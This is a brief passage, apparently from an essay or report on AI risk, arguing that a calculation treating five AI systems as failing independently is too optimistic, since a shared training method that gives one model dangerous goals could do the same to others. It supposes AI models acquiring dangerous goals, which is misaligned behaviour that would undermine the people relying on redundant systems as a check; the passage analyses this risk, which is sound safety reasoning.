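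The calculation also assumes that the five systems fail independently, which is too optimistic because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A shared training method that gives one model dangerous goals could easily do the same to the others.
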